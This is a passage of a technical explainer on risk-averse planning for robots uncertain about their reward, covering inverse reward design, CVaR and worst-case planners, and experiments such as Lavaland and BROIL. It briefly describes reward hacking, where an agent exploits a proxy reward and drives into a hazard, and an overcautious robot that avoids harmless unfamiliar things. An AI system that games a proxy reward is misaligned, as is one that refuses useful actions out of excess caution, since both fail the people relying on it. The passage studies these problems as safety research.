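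Some authors penalise the variance instead of the standard deviation. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) uses an exponential utility function, which is roughly the mean minus c/2 times the variance for small amounts of caution c. Crossing two lava squares instead of one doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so a variance penalty grows faster with exposure.

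They also distinguish between risk due to not knowing how the world works and risk due to chance. If the robot's wheels slip one time in ten, learning more about what people want won't change that. To guard only against uncertainty about the reward, the planner averages over the slips separately for each weight vector, then applies its cautious rule to those averages.

This caution should fade as the agent learns. Wang and Zhou prove that it does when the agent is unsure how its actions change the state. CVaR planning then understates a policy's true value by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. Their proof assumes that the number of observations of each state the agent may visit grows in proportion to N. The corresponding assumption for a reward weight fails when its feature never varies in training, so more training doesn't make the robot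 less cautious about lava.

### Drawing many samples, or acting on one

These rules need a posterior over the weights, but computing it exactly is rarely feasible. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) approximates it with a long list of weight vectors, in which each vector appears roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The algorithm starts at any vector, then repeatedly proposes a random neighbour and either moves there or stays. In the simplest version, it always moves to a more probable vector, and it moves to a less probable one with probability equal to the new vector's posterior probability divided by the current vector's.

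Before the robot saw one detour around the grass, it considered grass weights of −3 and −1 equally likely. The detour is 0.12 times as likely under −1 as under −3, so the algorithm always moves from −1 to −3 and moves back 12% of the time. In the long run it spends 89% of its steps at −3, which is the posterior probability of −3 under Bayes' rule.

Each step takes a lot of computation, because the computer has to work out the best behaviour for a proposed reward before it can tell how likely the demonstrations are under that reward. It may have to do this thousands of times. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) reverse the calculation. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes a long-run value for each action and calculates the reward from those values, which takes little more than a subtraction. It also uses the slope of the posterior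 to make large jumps to other probable values, since large random jumps are mostly rejected and small ones give nearly identical samples.

A *variational approximation* is faster. The researcher picks a family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and the computer adjusts the mean and spread to fit the posterior as closely as possible. The drawback is that the true posterior may not belong to that family.

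A cautious planner can fail if it relies on a poor approximation of the posterior. In 2026 Bajgar and colleagues tested their variational method on 100 random grids against ValueWalk and an older variational method from Chan and van der Schaar's *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The new method's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time and ValueWalk's 89%, but the older method's did so only 52% of the time, even though the testers had tuned its main setting in its favour. On a separate grid of nine squares, the older method gave five of them a standard deviation below 0.2 when the correct value was between 40 and 64. A planner using that posterior would treat those squares as almost risk-free, even though their rewards were highly uncertain.

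In reinforcement learning, "posterior sampling" also often refers to drawing a single set of values from the posterior and acting as if they were true. On the lava map, a draw of −5 sends the robot around the lava and a draw of 0 or +5 sends it across, so it crosses two times in three. This can be a sensible way to explore when the agent sees its reward after each attempt and has many attempts left. But a robot that is unsure what people want doesn't see the true reward, and it may not survive the first attempt. Wang and Zhou's agent instead draws several sets of values, plans for the CVaR across them, and uses more draws when it is supposed to be more cautious.

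The number of draws matters even more for a worst-case planner. Suppose the posterior on the lava weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the robot goes around the lava only if some draw falls below −4. This happens 21% of the time with 10 draws and 90% of the time with 100. An engineer who increases the number of draws to improve accuracy also makes the robot more cautious, perhaps without meaning to. CVaR doesn't have this problem, because its estimate converges to a fixed value as the number of draws grows.

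### How the prior decides the outcome

Going around the lava takes 4 extra steps, so the worst-case planner does it only if some plausible lava weight is below −4. If the three weights were −3, 0 and +3, the short path's worst return would be −7, and even the most cautious robot would cross. If the weights were −15, 0 and +1, their average would be −4.67, and even a risk-neutral robot would go around.

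The training data don't favor any of these sets of weights over the others. They do narrow the weights on familiar terrain, which makes the long path's return fairly certain. But whether a cautious rule protects the robot depends on how bad the prior allows lava to be, compared with how much reward the detour loses. Under a uniform prior, like the one in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the worst-case planner uses the lowest weight in the range.

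Methods without an explicit prior still need a similar assumption. Zhu and colleagues assume that the weight vector has a length of at most B. If the comparisons contain no information along some direction, the penalty in their method along that direction never falls below a constant times B, however many comparisons there are. Doubling B at least doubles this minimum penalty, even with no new evidence about what people want.

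### One worst case per trajectory, or one per step

The worst-case rule applies a single weight vector to a whole trajectory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider taking the minimum separately at each step:

ξ* = argmax_ξ Σ_t min_i wᵢ·φ(s_t)

where s_t is the state at step t. The two versions agree if the same weight vector is the worst at every step, as with a single patch of lava. They can disagree when there are two hazards.

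Suppose gravel and ice always appeared together in training. Demonstrations showed that a square with both carries an extra penalty of 3 points, but not which of the two causes it. The posterior gives equal probability to gravel carrying the whole penalty and to ice carrying it. On a new map, the short path crosses one square of gravel and one of ice. Its return is −7 under either possibility, so a planner that takes one worst case for the whole trajectory prefers it to the long path, which returns −8. A planner that takes the worst case separately at each step subtracts 3 for the gravel and 3 for the ice, gets −10, and chooses the long path, even though the posterior gives no probability to both carrying the penalty.

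Correlated features typically produce this result, because a higher value for one weight then implies a lower value for the other, and the per-step minimum ignores that connection.

The per-step version has practical advantages, though. An ordinary planning algorithm can handle it, since each state gets its lowest reward across the draws. It also needs fewer samples. If four unfamiliar terrains are each independently bad in a third of the draws, only one draw in 81 is bad on all four, whereas the per-step version needs only one bad draw for each terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that needing fewer samples is why it did better in their tests.

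The same choice comes up with CVaR. Wang and Zhou apply it at every step with a fresh draw of the unknown values, as though those values could change while the agent is moving.

### Worst compared with what?

Adding the same number to every path's return doesn't change which path is best under a given weight vector, even if the number differs between weight vectors. But a worst-case planner compares returns across weight vectors, so a shift that differs between them can change its choice.

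Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with two actions whose feature vectors are φ₁ and φ₂. Subtracting φ₂ from both gives the second action zero for every feature, so it scores 0 whatever the weights are. The first action then scores w·(φ₁ − φ₂), and a planner that compares worst-case scores picks the second action unless the first beats it under every weight vector in the posterior. Subtracting φ₁ instead gives the first action the same advantage. Neither shift changes the posterior, so the training evidence can't show which version is right.

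On the lava map, the choice of reference point can reverse the decision:

| Returns measured against | Worst case, short path | Worst case, long path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original zero | −9 | −8 | Long |
| The long path | −1 | 0 | Long |
| The short path | 0 | −9 | Short |
| All available paths | −1.3 | −9.0 | Short |

The mean planner crosses the lava in all four rows, because the short path is always 4 points better on average.

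The last row uses one of three reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose. It subtracts log Σ exp(w·φ(ξ′)), summed over the available paths, from each path's return, which gives the log-probability of that path under the exponential choice model. A path then scores well if it compares well with the alternatives under every weight vector. This makes the robot less cautious in this example, because the long path's return is 9 points lower than the short path's if lava is worth +5, while the short path's return is never more than 1 point lower than the long path's.

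Another proposal is to give the starting state a value of 0 under all weights. The robot then tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain, which is safe for a lawnmower but less safe for a car on a motorway. The remaining option, which did best in the paper's tests, is to compare each plan with the average feature counts from training. Those counts include no lava, so the robot treats entering lava as a risk compared with its normal behaviour.

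Zhu and colleagues find the same problem with a constant feature. Suppose two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature can't affect the choice, and comparisons between the actions contain no information about its weight. Their method adds a small number to the information in every direction so that the penalty stays finite. If that number is 0.01, the penalties are proportional to 10.05 and 10.00. Nearly all of each penalty comes from uncertainty about the first weight, which makes the two actions look almost equally uncertain. If the second action is used as a reference and its features are subtracted from both, the penalties become proportional to about 1 and 0. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

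### The pot of gold

A cautious robot avoids lava because lava is unfamiliar, and it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this objection to their own method. Brown and colleagues add the example of a self-driving car so cautious that it never merges onto a busy highway. On the lava map, going around leaves the robot 1 point better off in one case out of three and 4 or 9 points worse off in the other two.

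Theory supports the objection. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic agent does nearly as well as any policy whose features the comparisons cover well, but their bound on its loss is weak if the comparisons cover the best policy's features poorly. There is less experimental support. In a simulated option-trading task, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis found that an agent using CVaR was overly cautious. But their exponential-utility agent with the mildest of the three settings they tried was overly cautious too, so CVaR may not have been the cause.

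One reply is to be only partly risk-averse. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that meets an unknown object in the road with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unknown pattern on the floor, where a mistake matters much less. Their mixed criterion partly adjusts to the stakes. With λ = 0.5, the robot crosses lava if the possible weights are −5, 0 and +5, but goes around if they are −100, 0 and +100. In the second case it would cross only with λ above 0.96. It would also go around a pot of gold with the same three possible weights, since no value of λ can make it treat two things differently when their posteriors are identical.

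Brown and colleagues also propose measuring each plan against a baseline, such as the demonstrator's behaviour, and applying CVaR to the difference. This can prevent worst-case planning from sending the robot across lava just to save steps. Suppose an ordinary step might lose 1 or 3 points, and the lava weight is still −5, 0 or +5. The long path's worst return is −24 and the short path's is −17, so the worst-case robot crosses the lava. If the demonstrator took the long path and that is the baseline, the short path could come out 1 point worse, while the long path always scores 0, so the robot goes around. The baseline is a justified reference point because a person chose that behaviour. It also ties the robot to what the person did, so under the most cautious settings the robot would leave the gold alone if the demonstrator had never picked any up.

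The robot could also ask someone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) reduced the posterior to its mean in its experiments, but suggests using the full posterior to find uncertain features and ask about them. If the robot knew the lava weight before setting out, its average return would be −3.67, which is 4.33 points better than the worst-case planner's but only 0.33 better than the mean planner's.

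## Experiments with a designed reward: Lavaland

A cautious planner needs a posterior over the reward weights. Inverse reward design produces one when the only evidence is a hand-written reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined it with worst-case planning and tested this on simulated maps called Lavaland. The robot's training maps had only dirt, grass and a target, but the test maps also contained lava.

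### A written reward as evidence

The method assumes that designers are likely to write a proxy to the extent that it leads to behaviour with high true reward in the training environment. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's lead author, gave an example in an interview with Filan (2021) for the podcast AXRP. A company fills a warehouse with mock living rooms and hires roboticists to adjust a tidying robot's reward until the robot behaves well there. The reward they settle on is good evidence of what the company wants in rooms like those, but poor evidence of what it wants when the robot encounters anything the warehouse lacked.

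Let w̃ be the weights of the proxy and w the true weights. The designer expects the robot to follow the exponential rule, so that under the proxy w̃ it takes trajectory ξ with probability proportional to exp(w̃·φ(ξ)). Let φ̃ be the average feature counts that result in the training environment. Writing w̃ then earns a true reward of w·φ̃ on average, and the designer chooses among proxies by the same exponential rule:

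P(w̃|w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Here β measures how reliably the designer picks good reward functions. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(w|w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w), where Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ̃′) dw̃′

The integral runs over every proxy w̃′ the designer could have written, and φ̃′ is the average behaviour each would have produced. The proxy's weights affect the posterior only through the behaviour they cause.

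Suppose the designer can give grass a weight of −3 or −1 on the small map from the start, with dirt at −1 and the target at +10 in both cases.

| Proxy | Chance that the robot takes the detour | True reward if grass is really −3 | True reward if grass is really −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass at −3 | 98% | 3.93 | 4.04 |
| Grass at −1 | 12% | 0.48 | 5.76 |

With β = 1, a designer whose true weight is −3 writes −3 about 97% of the time, and a designer whose true weight is −1 writes −3 15% of the time. If the two true weights were equally likely beforehand, a proxy of −3 raises the probability that the true weight is −3 from 50% to 87%. One demonstration of the detour raised it to 89%, so on this map the proxy and the demonstration are about equally informative. No route crosses lava, so adding a lava weight would not change the numbers in the table.

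Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret speech. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that some aren't, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Leaving something out is informative only if including it would have helped, and a lava penalty wouldn't have helped Alice on maps without lava.

The model of the designer treats mistakes as random, with serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, and does not account for systematic bias. It also ignores how the training environment was chosen, although Hadfield-Menell told Filan that designers tend to choose environments that convey what they think matters. The robot therefore cannot distinguish a designer who left lava out because it is unimportant from one who forgot it exists.

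### Two ways to approximate the constant

Dividing by Z(w) keeps a reward function from seeming well supported just because it gives everything a high score. If the true target weight were 1,000 instead of 10, exp(β w·φ̃) would be much larger for both proxies in the table, although neither would improve relative to the other. Z(w) contains the same factor, so the increase cancels.

Z(w) takes a lot of computation because a separate planning problem must be solved for each proxy in the integral. It also depends on w, so it does not cancel the way a constant would in Markov chain Monte Carlo, which uses only ratios of posterior probabilities. Statisticians call a likelihood like this *doubly intractable*.

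The first approximation replaces the integral with a sample. The computer draws N proxies w_i at random, plans with each one in the training environment, and records the resulting feature counts φ_i. It then uses

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σ exp(β w·φ_i)

where φ_w is the feature counts from planning with w itself. The computer can reuse the φ_i for every candidate w, so each new candidate costs only one planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that including the first term helped. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, suggests a reason: the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and φ_w gives the largest value of w·φ that any behaviour can reach. If the random sample happened to contain no proxy that does well under w, the constant would otherwise come out too small and w would look too probable.

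The first term is w·φ_w in the online version of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper, exp(w·φ_w) in the conference version, and exp(β w·φ_w) in the thesis. The thesis has the form that makes sense. Without the exponential, the term is negative whenever every route loses more reward than the target gives, and it could make a probability negative. Without the β, the posterior would change when someone adds a constant to every trajectory's features, which it shouldn't, as shown below.

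The second approximation integrates over the trajectories the robot could take instead of the proxies the designer could write:

Z_ME(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

The "ME" stands for maximum entropy, because the integral is the constant from Ziebart and colleagues' inverse reinforcement learning. The posterior becomes

P(w|w̃) ∝ P(w) × [exp(w·φ̃) / ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ]^β

The expression in square brackets is the likelihood of one demonstration with feature counts φ̃. Raising it to the power β gives the likelihood of β such demonstrations. So the robot plans with the proxy in the training environment, records its average feature counts, and then runs inverse reinforcement learning as if a person had demonstrated that behaviour β times. A higher β means that the robot trusts the designer more. On the small map, with β = 1, this method assigns a probability of 88% to a grass weight of −3, compared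 with 87% under the original formula.

### Adding a constant to every trajectory

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding the same vector φ₀ to the feature counts of every training trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged, whether it uses Z(w) or Z_ME(w).

The shift adds w̃·φ₀ to the proxy reward of every trajectory, which alters no comparison between them. The robot therefore behaves as before, and its average feature counts become φ̃ + φ₀. The same holds for every other proxy the designer could have written, so the likelihood becomes

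exp(β w·(φ̃ + φ₀)) / ∫ exp(β w·(φ̃′ + φ₀)) dw̃′

The factor exp(β w·φ₀) doesn't depend on w̃′, so it comes out of the integral and cancels with the same factor in the numerator. With the second approximation, the shift multiplies the integral over trajectories by exp(w·φ₀). Raising this to the power β gives exp(β w·φ₀), which also cancels.

For a constant feature, one can choose φ₀ to make its count 0 on every training trajectory without changing the posterior. A training map where every route crosses exactly one square of lava therefore gives the robot no more information about lava than a map with none.

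The shift has to add the same total to every trajectory. Adding 1 to some feature on every square of the small map would add 5 to the straight route and 7 to the detour, which is two squares longer, and this would change the choice between them. In the paper, every trajectory has the same number of steps, so an equal shift on every square adds the same total to each trajectory.

### Four versions of Lavaland

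Lavaland is a grid on which the robot moves up, down, left or right. The true reward is higher when the robot reaches the target quickly, stays off the grass and avoids lava. A random generator makes the maps and tends to give neighbouring squares the same terrain. Training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

The four versions differ in what the proxy can depend on.

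| Condition | What the proxy depends on | How lava appears to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lava indicator | Yes/no features for dirt, grass, target and lava | As its own feature, always 0 in training |
| Two sensors | Six yes/no features, three from each sensor | As target on one sensor and grass on the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers for each square | As an unfamiliar combination of numbers |
| Classifier outputs | A label computed from the 50 numbers | As dirt, grass or target |

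In each condition, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a literal agent with agents that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning, one for each approximation of the constant. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. They report the results in words and in bar charts without printed values. The charts' axes end at 40% of runs for the first two conditions and at 80% for the other two.

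The lava indicator experiment repeats the small map's problem on a larger grid. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew the proxy reward at random. The agents using inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal agent.

The two-sensor experiment is the earlier reward-hacking example, with six features that form three perfectly correlated pairs in training. According to the thesis, which describes the test more clearly than the paper does, the proxy uses only sensor one, and lava reads as a target on sensor one and as grass on sensor two.

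Suppose the robot is sure that a square is worth +10 when both sensors read it as a target and −3 when both read it as grass, but is unsure how to split either value between the sensors. A lava square is then worth +10 if all the weight belongs to sensor one and −3 if it all belongs to sensor two. The real target is worth +10 either way, so a worst-case planner goes there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their agents stepped on the deceptive squares less often than the literal agent did.

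With only those two possibilities, the robot would cross lava as readily as grass, because the lowest reward either one gives a lava square is −3. To avoid lava more strongly, the robot has to consider more extreme splits. For example, −10 and +20 on the two target readings also add up to +10, but the −10 combined with −3 on sensor two's grass reading makes a lava square worth −13. The training evidence allows such splits, but how much weight the robot gives them depends on its prior.

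**Raw observations.** The first two conditions are unrealistic, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, because a designer who forgot about lava wouldn't have built a feature for it. In the third condition, the robot sees 50 numbers on each square, drawn from a Gaussian distribution specific to that square's terrain. The designer wants a target square to be worth +1, a dirt square +0.1 and a grass square −0.2. To turn these values into a proxy, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 1,000 examples of these three terrains and fitted a linear regression from the 50 numbers to the intended reward. The regression also assigns lava a value, which is arbitrary because the examples included no lava.

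The results were much like those in the first two conditions, though plotted on a taller axis. The agents using inverse reward design avoided lava even though they had not been given a lava feature. Part of the explanation is that there are 50 weights and only three familiar terrains. If the terrains' average observations are linearly independent, the weights can change in 47 independent ways without altering the average reward of dirt, grass or target. Unless lava's average observation is a linear combination of the other three, some of those changes make lava much worse. Individual squares vary around their terrain's average, so the training behaviour provides only a little evidence about such changes.

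**Classifier outputs.** In the fourth condition, the designer first trains a classifier to label squares as dirt, grass or target, then assigns the intended rewards to those labels. All the agents did worse here.

The literal agent did worse because the classifier had to give each lava square one of three familiar labels, and a single square labelled "target" was enough to attract the robot. If a map has five lava squares, and the classifier independently labels each one a target a third of the time, there is an 87% chance that at least one is labelled a target.

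This kind of mistake happens before the planner accounts for any uncertainty about the reward. If an agent's reward depended only on the labels, a lava square labelled "target" would be worth as much as a real target under every possible weight vector, so even a cautious planner would treat it as a target and drive in.

The agents using inverse reward design had some chance of doing better because they considered rewards that depend on the raw observations. But the behaviour they had to explain came from planning on classified terrain, and a terrain label isn't a linear function of the 50 numbers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that the inference had to find a linear reward that matched this behaviour and also estimate how uncertain that reward was. Finding a matching reward is considerably easier when the proxy is already linear in the raw observations.

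### Getting the cautious planner to work

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" and that it took him a long time to find out why. The cause was the invariance that the proposition describes. Nothing determines the constant that a weight vector adds to every trajectory's reward, so it drifts randomly while the sampler runs.

Suppose the sampler returns two weight vectors in the earlier example, where the choice is between a 4-step path across lava and an 8-step path around it. The first sets lava at −5 and happens to add 20 to every path, and the second sets lava at +5 and happens to subtract 20 from every path.

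| | Path across lava | Path around |
|---|---|---|
| First vector (lava −5, constant +20) | 11 | 12 |
| Second vector (lava +5, constant −20) | −19 | −28 |
| Worst case | −19 | −28 |

The second vector gives the worst case for both paths only because of its constant. It also happens to favour lava, so the cautious robot crosses it. Without the constants, the worst cases would be −9 and −8, and the robot would go around. The thesis argues that the constants would cancel out with perfect inference, but a limited sample doesn't guarantee this.

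The remedy is to measure every weight vector's rewards from a common reference point. Hadfield-Menell said in the interview that this reference point determines what the robot falls back on when it is very uncertain, and that the designer has to choose it because the robot can't work out its own fallback.

Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared taking the worst case at each step with taking it over the whole trajectory. They tested both options with each of their three proposed reference points, on both the lava-indicator and two-sensor features. This choice made the biggest difference, and the per-step version was substantially more robust. They suspect this is because it needs fewer samples. If so, its advantage came from compensating for poor inference, and a better sampler might reduce that advantage.

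The average feature counts from training worked best as a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the training and test maps are similar. With lava on only 5% of squares, the robot can usually find a route much like the ones it took in training. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation, and a river of lava between the robot and the target would be a harder case for the average feature counts.

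They picked the planner using the features of the first two conditions, so the results there show it at its best. The other two conditions are a somewhat more independent test, though they use the same kind of map and the same hazard.

### When no plausible reward penalises the hazard

Worst-case planning helps only if at least one weight vector in the posterior assigns lava a low reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that inverse reward design can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some probability to a good approximation of the true reward. They show how it can fail with an example in which terrain is described by its colour.

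Suppose the robot sees each square as three numbers, the amounts of red, green and blue. Grass is pure green (0, 1, 0), the target is yellow (1, 1, 0) and lava is pure red (1, 0, 0). If training has established that grass is worth −3 and the target +10, the weight on green must be −3, and the weights on red and green must add up to +10. The weight on red, and therefore the value of a lava square, must be +13, so every reward that fits the evidence makes lava worth more than the target. The posterior has no spread in the value of lava, so taking more samples or planning for a smaller share of worst cases won't stop the robot from driving into it.

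The 50-number version of Lavaland avoids this because it has many more weights than familiar terrains. With three colours and three familiar terrains, there are usually no extra weights.

However, adding features can also make the robot avoid squares that are safe. Each additional undetermined direction is another way for an unfamiliar square to look dangerous, and many unfamiliar squares in the real world are harmless. The robot needs enough features to be uncertain about lava, but not so many that it treats every unfamiliar square as dangerous.

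### What can be learned from a world with known lava

Lavaland shows that the method can keep a robot away from a hazard left out of its reward function, given suitable features. The experiments provide less evidence about which part of the method is responsible. The main comparison is between a literal agent and agents that have both a posterior and a worst-case planner. No agent plans with the posterior's mean, though Hadfield-Menell told Filan that such an agent wouldn't behave much differently from the literal agent.

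The prior also matters, because it supplies the low lava weights that make the planner avoid lava. A peer reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' draft complained that it didn't address the choice of prior. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell said they used a Gaussian prior "because we're being lazy", and that one with a heavy tail of catastrophic failures would be more appropriate. Filan pointed out that a symmetric heavy tail wouldn't be enough, because the possible windfalls would balance the possible disasters. Hadfield-Menell agreed that only the bad tail should be heavy. He sees risk aversion partly as a way to get the effect of such a prior without specifying it.

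The training evidence makes the agent confident only about dirt and grass. A much simpler rule, such as avoiding any square that looks unlike those in training, might have done as well on these maps, but the experiments don't include one. Lava is the only new terrain in Lavaland, so testing whether a method can tell harmful new terrain from harmless new terrain would require maps that contain both.

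The outcome measure has a similar gap. It counts only runs that touch lava, so a robot that never leaves its starting square gets a perfect score. It doesn't measure whether caution makes trips longer or keeps the robot from reaching its target.

The experiments also did not test the assumption about designers, because no person adjusted a reward until the robot behaved well. In the first two conditions the proxy was random, and in the other two it came from fixed values and a regression or classifier. Another reviewer found the small test problems suitable as a proof of concept but wanted to see a real-world task with a reward obtained from a human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list studies with human subjects as future work. The method would also have to use less computation to handle larger tasks, because the inference solves planning problems explicitly.

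Filan also questioned whether the lava example is really about reward. A robot that doesn't know lava will destroy it is missing a fact about how the world works. If it did know, even Alice's original proxy would give it a reason to stay out, because a destroyed robot never reaches the target. He proposed a clearer case, in which the robot drives through lava unharmed but comes out too hot for people to touch. The distinction affects which remedies work. Hadfield-Menell explained that some other methods for avoiding side effects penalise actions the robot can't undo. Those methods would keep it out of lava that traps or destroys it, but not out of lava that is bad only because people dislike the result.

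The experimenters also knew in advance that lava was the hazard, which let them count the failures. A designer who knows this could more easily put some lava in the training environment and adjust the reward until the robot avoids it, an option Hadfield-Menell himself mentions.

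## Experiments that learn from demonstrations

Demonstrations, such as a person driving a robot around a map, give the robot the same kind of evidence as a written reward, with the same gaps. Experiments on the risk of relying on such evidence began in 2017, the same year as Lavaland, with a method for checking a policy.

### Checking a policy before using it

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how far a given policy's return might fall below the best possible return. They draw weight vectors from the posterior, calculate this loss under each, and report the value at risk. At the 95% level, this is the loss that the policy exceeds in 5% of the posterior.

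With 2,000 draws sorted from the smallest loss to the largest, the obvious estimate of the 95th percentile is the 1,900th loss. Brown and Niekum allow for sampling error by using a slightly larger loss, the 1,916th, which gives 95% confidence that the estimate isn't too low. That confidence accounts only for sampling error, so the bound can still be wrong if the posterior is wrong.

Multiplying every weight by ten would multiply the loss by ten without changing which behaviour is best. To fix the scale, the experiments require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1, so no weight can be below −1.

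On 200 random nine-by-nine grids with eight kinds of terrain, the 95% bound exceeded the true loss by an average of 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. It was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of trials. An earlier theoretical bound by Syed and Schapire was 143 after one demonstration and 48 after nine, although no policy on these maps can lose more than 20. The test favored the bound because the true weights came from the range covered by the learner's uniform prior.

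The bound also depends on β, which sets how reliable the demonstrator is assumed to be. In one test, the demonstrator made a random move one time in five. With β at 50, which assumes a nearly perfect demonstrator, the bound often fell below the true loss. The bound stayed accurate for values of β above 1 and up to 10.

Brown and Niekum then gave the learner one demonstration on a simulated highway, in which a car changed lanes at random but hit nothing. They used the demonstration to rank three policies, and compared their bound with one that assumes the worst possible weights for each policy, even if the demonstration makes those weights unlikely.

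| Policy | Average collisions | Bound using the posterior | Bound using the worst weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-weights bound ranks the only safe policy last because that policy prefers the right lane. Its lane counts are very different from those of a car that changes lanes at random, and the worst reward puts all its weight on that difference. The posterior gives such a reward little probability, because a demonstrator who hated the right lane would have avoided it.

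Finally, Brown and Niekum used the bound to improve a policy. On a small grid of white and red squares, one demonstration showed that red was worse than white but not by how much. The best-fitting reward made red only slightly worse. Starting from the policy for that reward, they changed the action in one square at a time, always choosing the change that most reduced the 99% value at risk, until no change reduced it further. The resulting policy avoided the red squares. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later method that uses the same measure to decide where to ask for another demonstration.

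### Combining the mean and the worst share

A search that changes one square at a time can stop at a policy that no single change improves, even though a better policy exists. Finding the policy with the best value at risk is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for large problems. In 2020 Brown and colleagues therefore used conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of cases, in Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL).

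BROIL's planner chooses u(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. Visits further in the future count for less, by a factor γ (gamma) for each step. If the posterior sample contains N weight vectors, and ψᵢ (psi) is how well the policy does under the i-th of them, the planner solves

maximise over u and σ: λ × (1/N) Σ ψᵢ + (1 − λ) × [σ − (1/(qN)) Σ max(0, σ − ψᵢ)]

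subject to: Σₐ u(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) u(s, a) for every state s′, and u ≥ 0

The first part of the objective is the mean, and the part in square brackets is the CVaR for the worst share q. The constraint requires the number of visits to a state to equal the chance of starting there, p₀, plus the discounted arrivals from other states. The planner recovers the policy by dividing u(s, a) by the total for all actions in state s.

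Adding one variable for each weight vector replaces the maximum with ordinary inequalities, which makes the problem a linear program. Brown and colleagues solved it on a laptop for a grid of 3,600 squares in about two minutes, not counting the time to sample the posterior.

The absolute version of ψ is ψᵢ = wᵢ·μ(u), where μ(u) is the policy's expected feature counts. The relative version is ψᵢ = wᵢ·(μ(u) − μ_E), where μ_E is the demonstrator's average counts.

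Brown and colleagues compared them on another grid of red and white squares. One demonstration led through white squares to an exit in the bottom right corner. It showed some preference for white over red and for leaving the grid, but gave no information about what to do in the top right, where the short route out crosses red. They drew 2,000 weight vectors from the posterior and planned for the worst 5%.

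With full risk aversion (λ = 0), the absolute version still cut through a red square, while the relative version avoided red. As λ increased, the relative version tended more toward the shortcut, and at λ = 1, where only the mean counts, the policy crossed red squares.

Risk aversion led across red because the posterior contained weight vectors that made white squares expensive and red ones only slightly more so. The scale matters here too. Brown and colleagues required every weight vector to have length 1, so red could be very bad only if white was nearly free. Suppose the shortcut has three white squares and one red, the safe path has five white squares, and the demonstrator also crossed five white squares. Ignoring discounting, two possible weight vectors give these returns:

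| Weights | Shortcut | Safe path | Shortcut relative to demonstrator | Safe path relative to demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White −0.1, red −0.995 | −1.30 | −0.50 | −0.80 | 0 |
| White −0.7, red −0.714 | −2.81 | −3.50 | +0.69 | 0 |
| Worst case | −2.81 | −3.50 | −0.80 | 0 |

Both paths have their lowest absolute return in the second row, where the penalty for red is almost the same as for white and the shorter path has the higher return. If we instead measure returns relative to the demonstrator's, the shortcut does worst in the first row, where red is much worse than white.

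Brown and colleagues compared policies on this grid by their returns across the posterior, and BROIL did better than maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and an older worst-case method. The older method assumes the worst weights whether or not they fit the demonstration, and tries to match the demonstrator's feature counts. Its policy always avoided red but moved so randomly that it did not always leave the grid quickly. The comparison shows that BROIL handles the posterior's uncertainty well, but because there was no chosen true reward for this grid, it can't test whether the posterior was right about red.

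BROIL can also plan from a prior alone, without demonstrations. In a second example, a factory has to decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Under the prior, not replacing parts has a low average cost, but the chance of a very high cost grows as a machine ages. The factory never replaces anything if it plans for the mean, but if it plans for the worst 1%, it always replaces parts in the oldest machines and sometimes does so at the two stages before that. All the protection in this example comes from the prior's long tail of high costs and from planning for that tail.

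### A robot that had never seen mud

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment much closer to the lava story. The researchers simulated a wheeled robot, the Clearpath Warthog, in a three-dimensional village with asphalt, grass and mud. A person steered it around a part of the village without mud, keeping almost entirely to the asphalt. The robot then had to reach waypoints in muddy areas.

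Their learner considers only four values for each terrain's weight: −2, −1, 0 and 1. With three terrains, that makes 64 weight vectors, few enough to calculate the posterior for each one directly. The learner then measures how uncertain each terrain's weight is by its normalised entropy,

H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k) / log₂ 4

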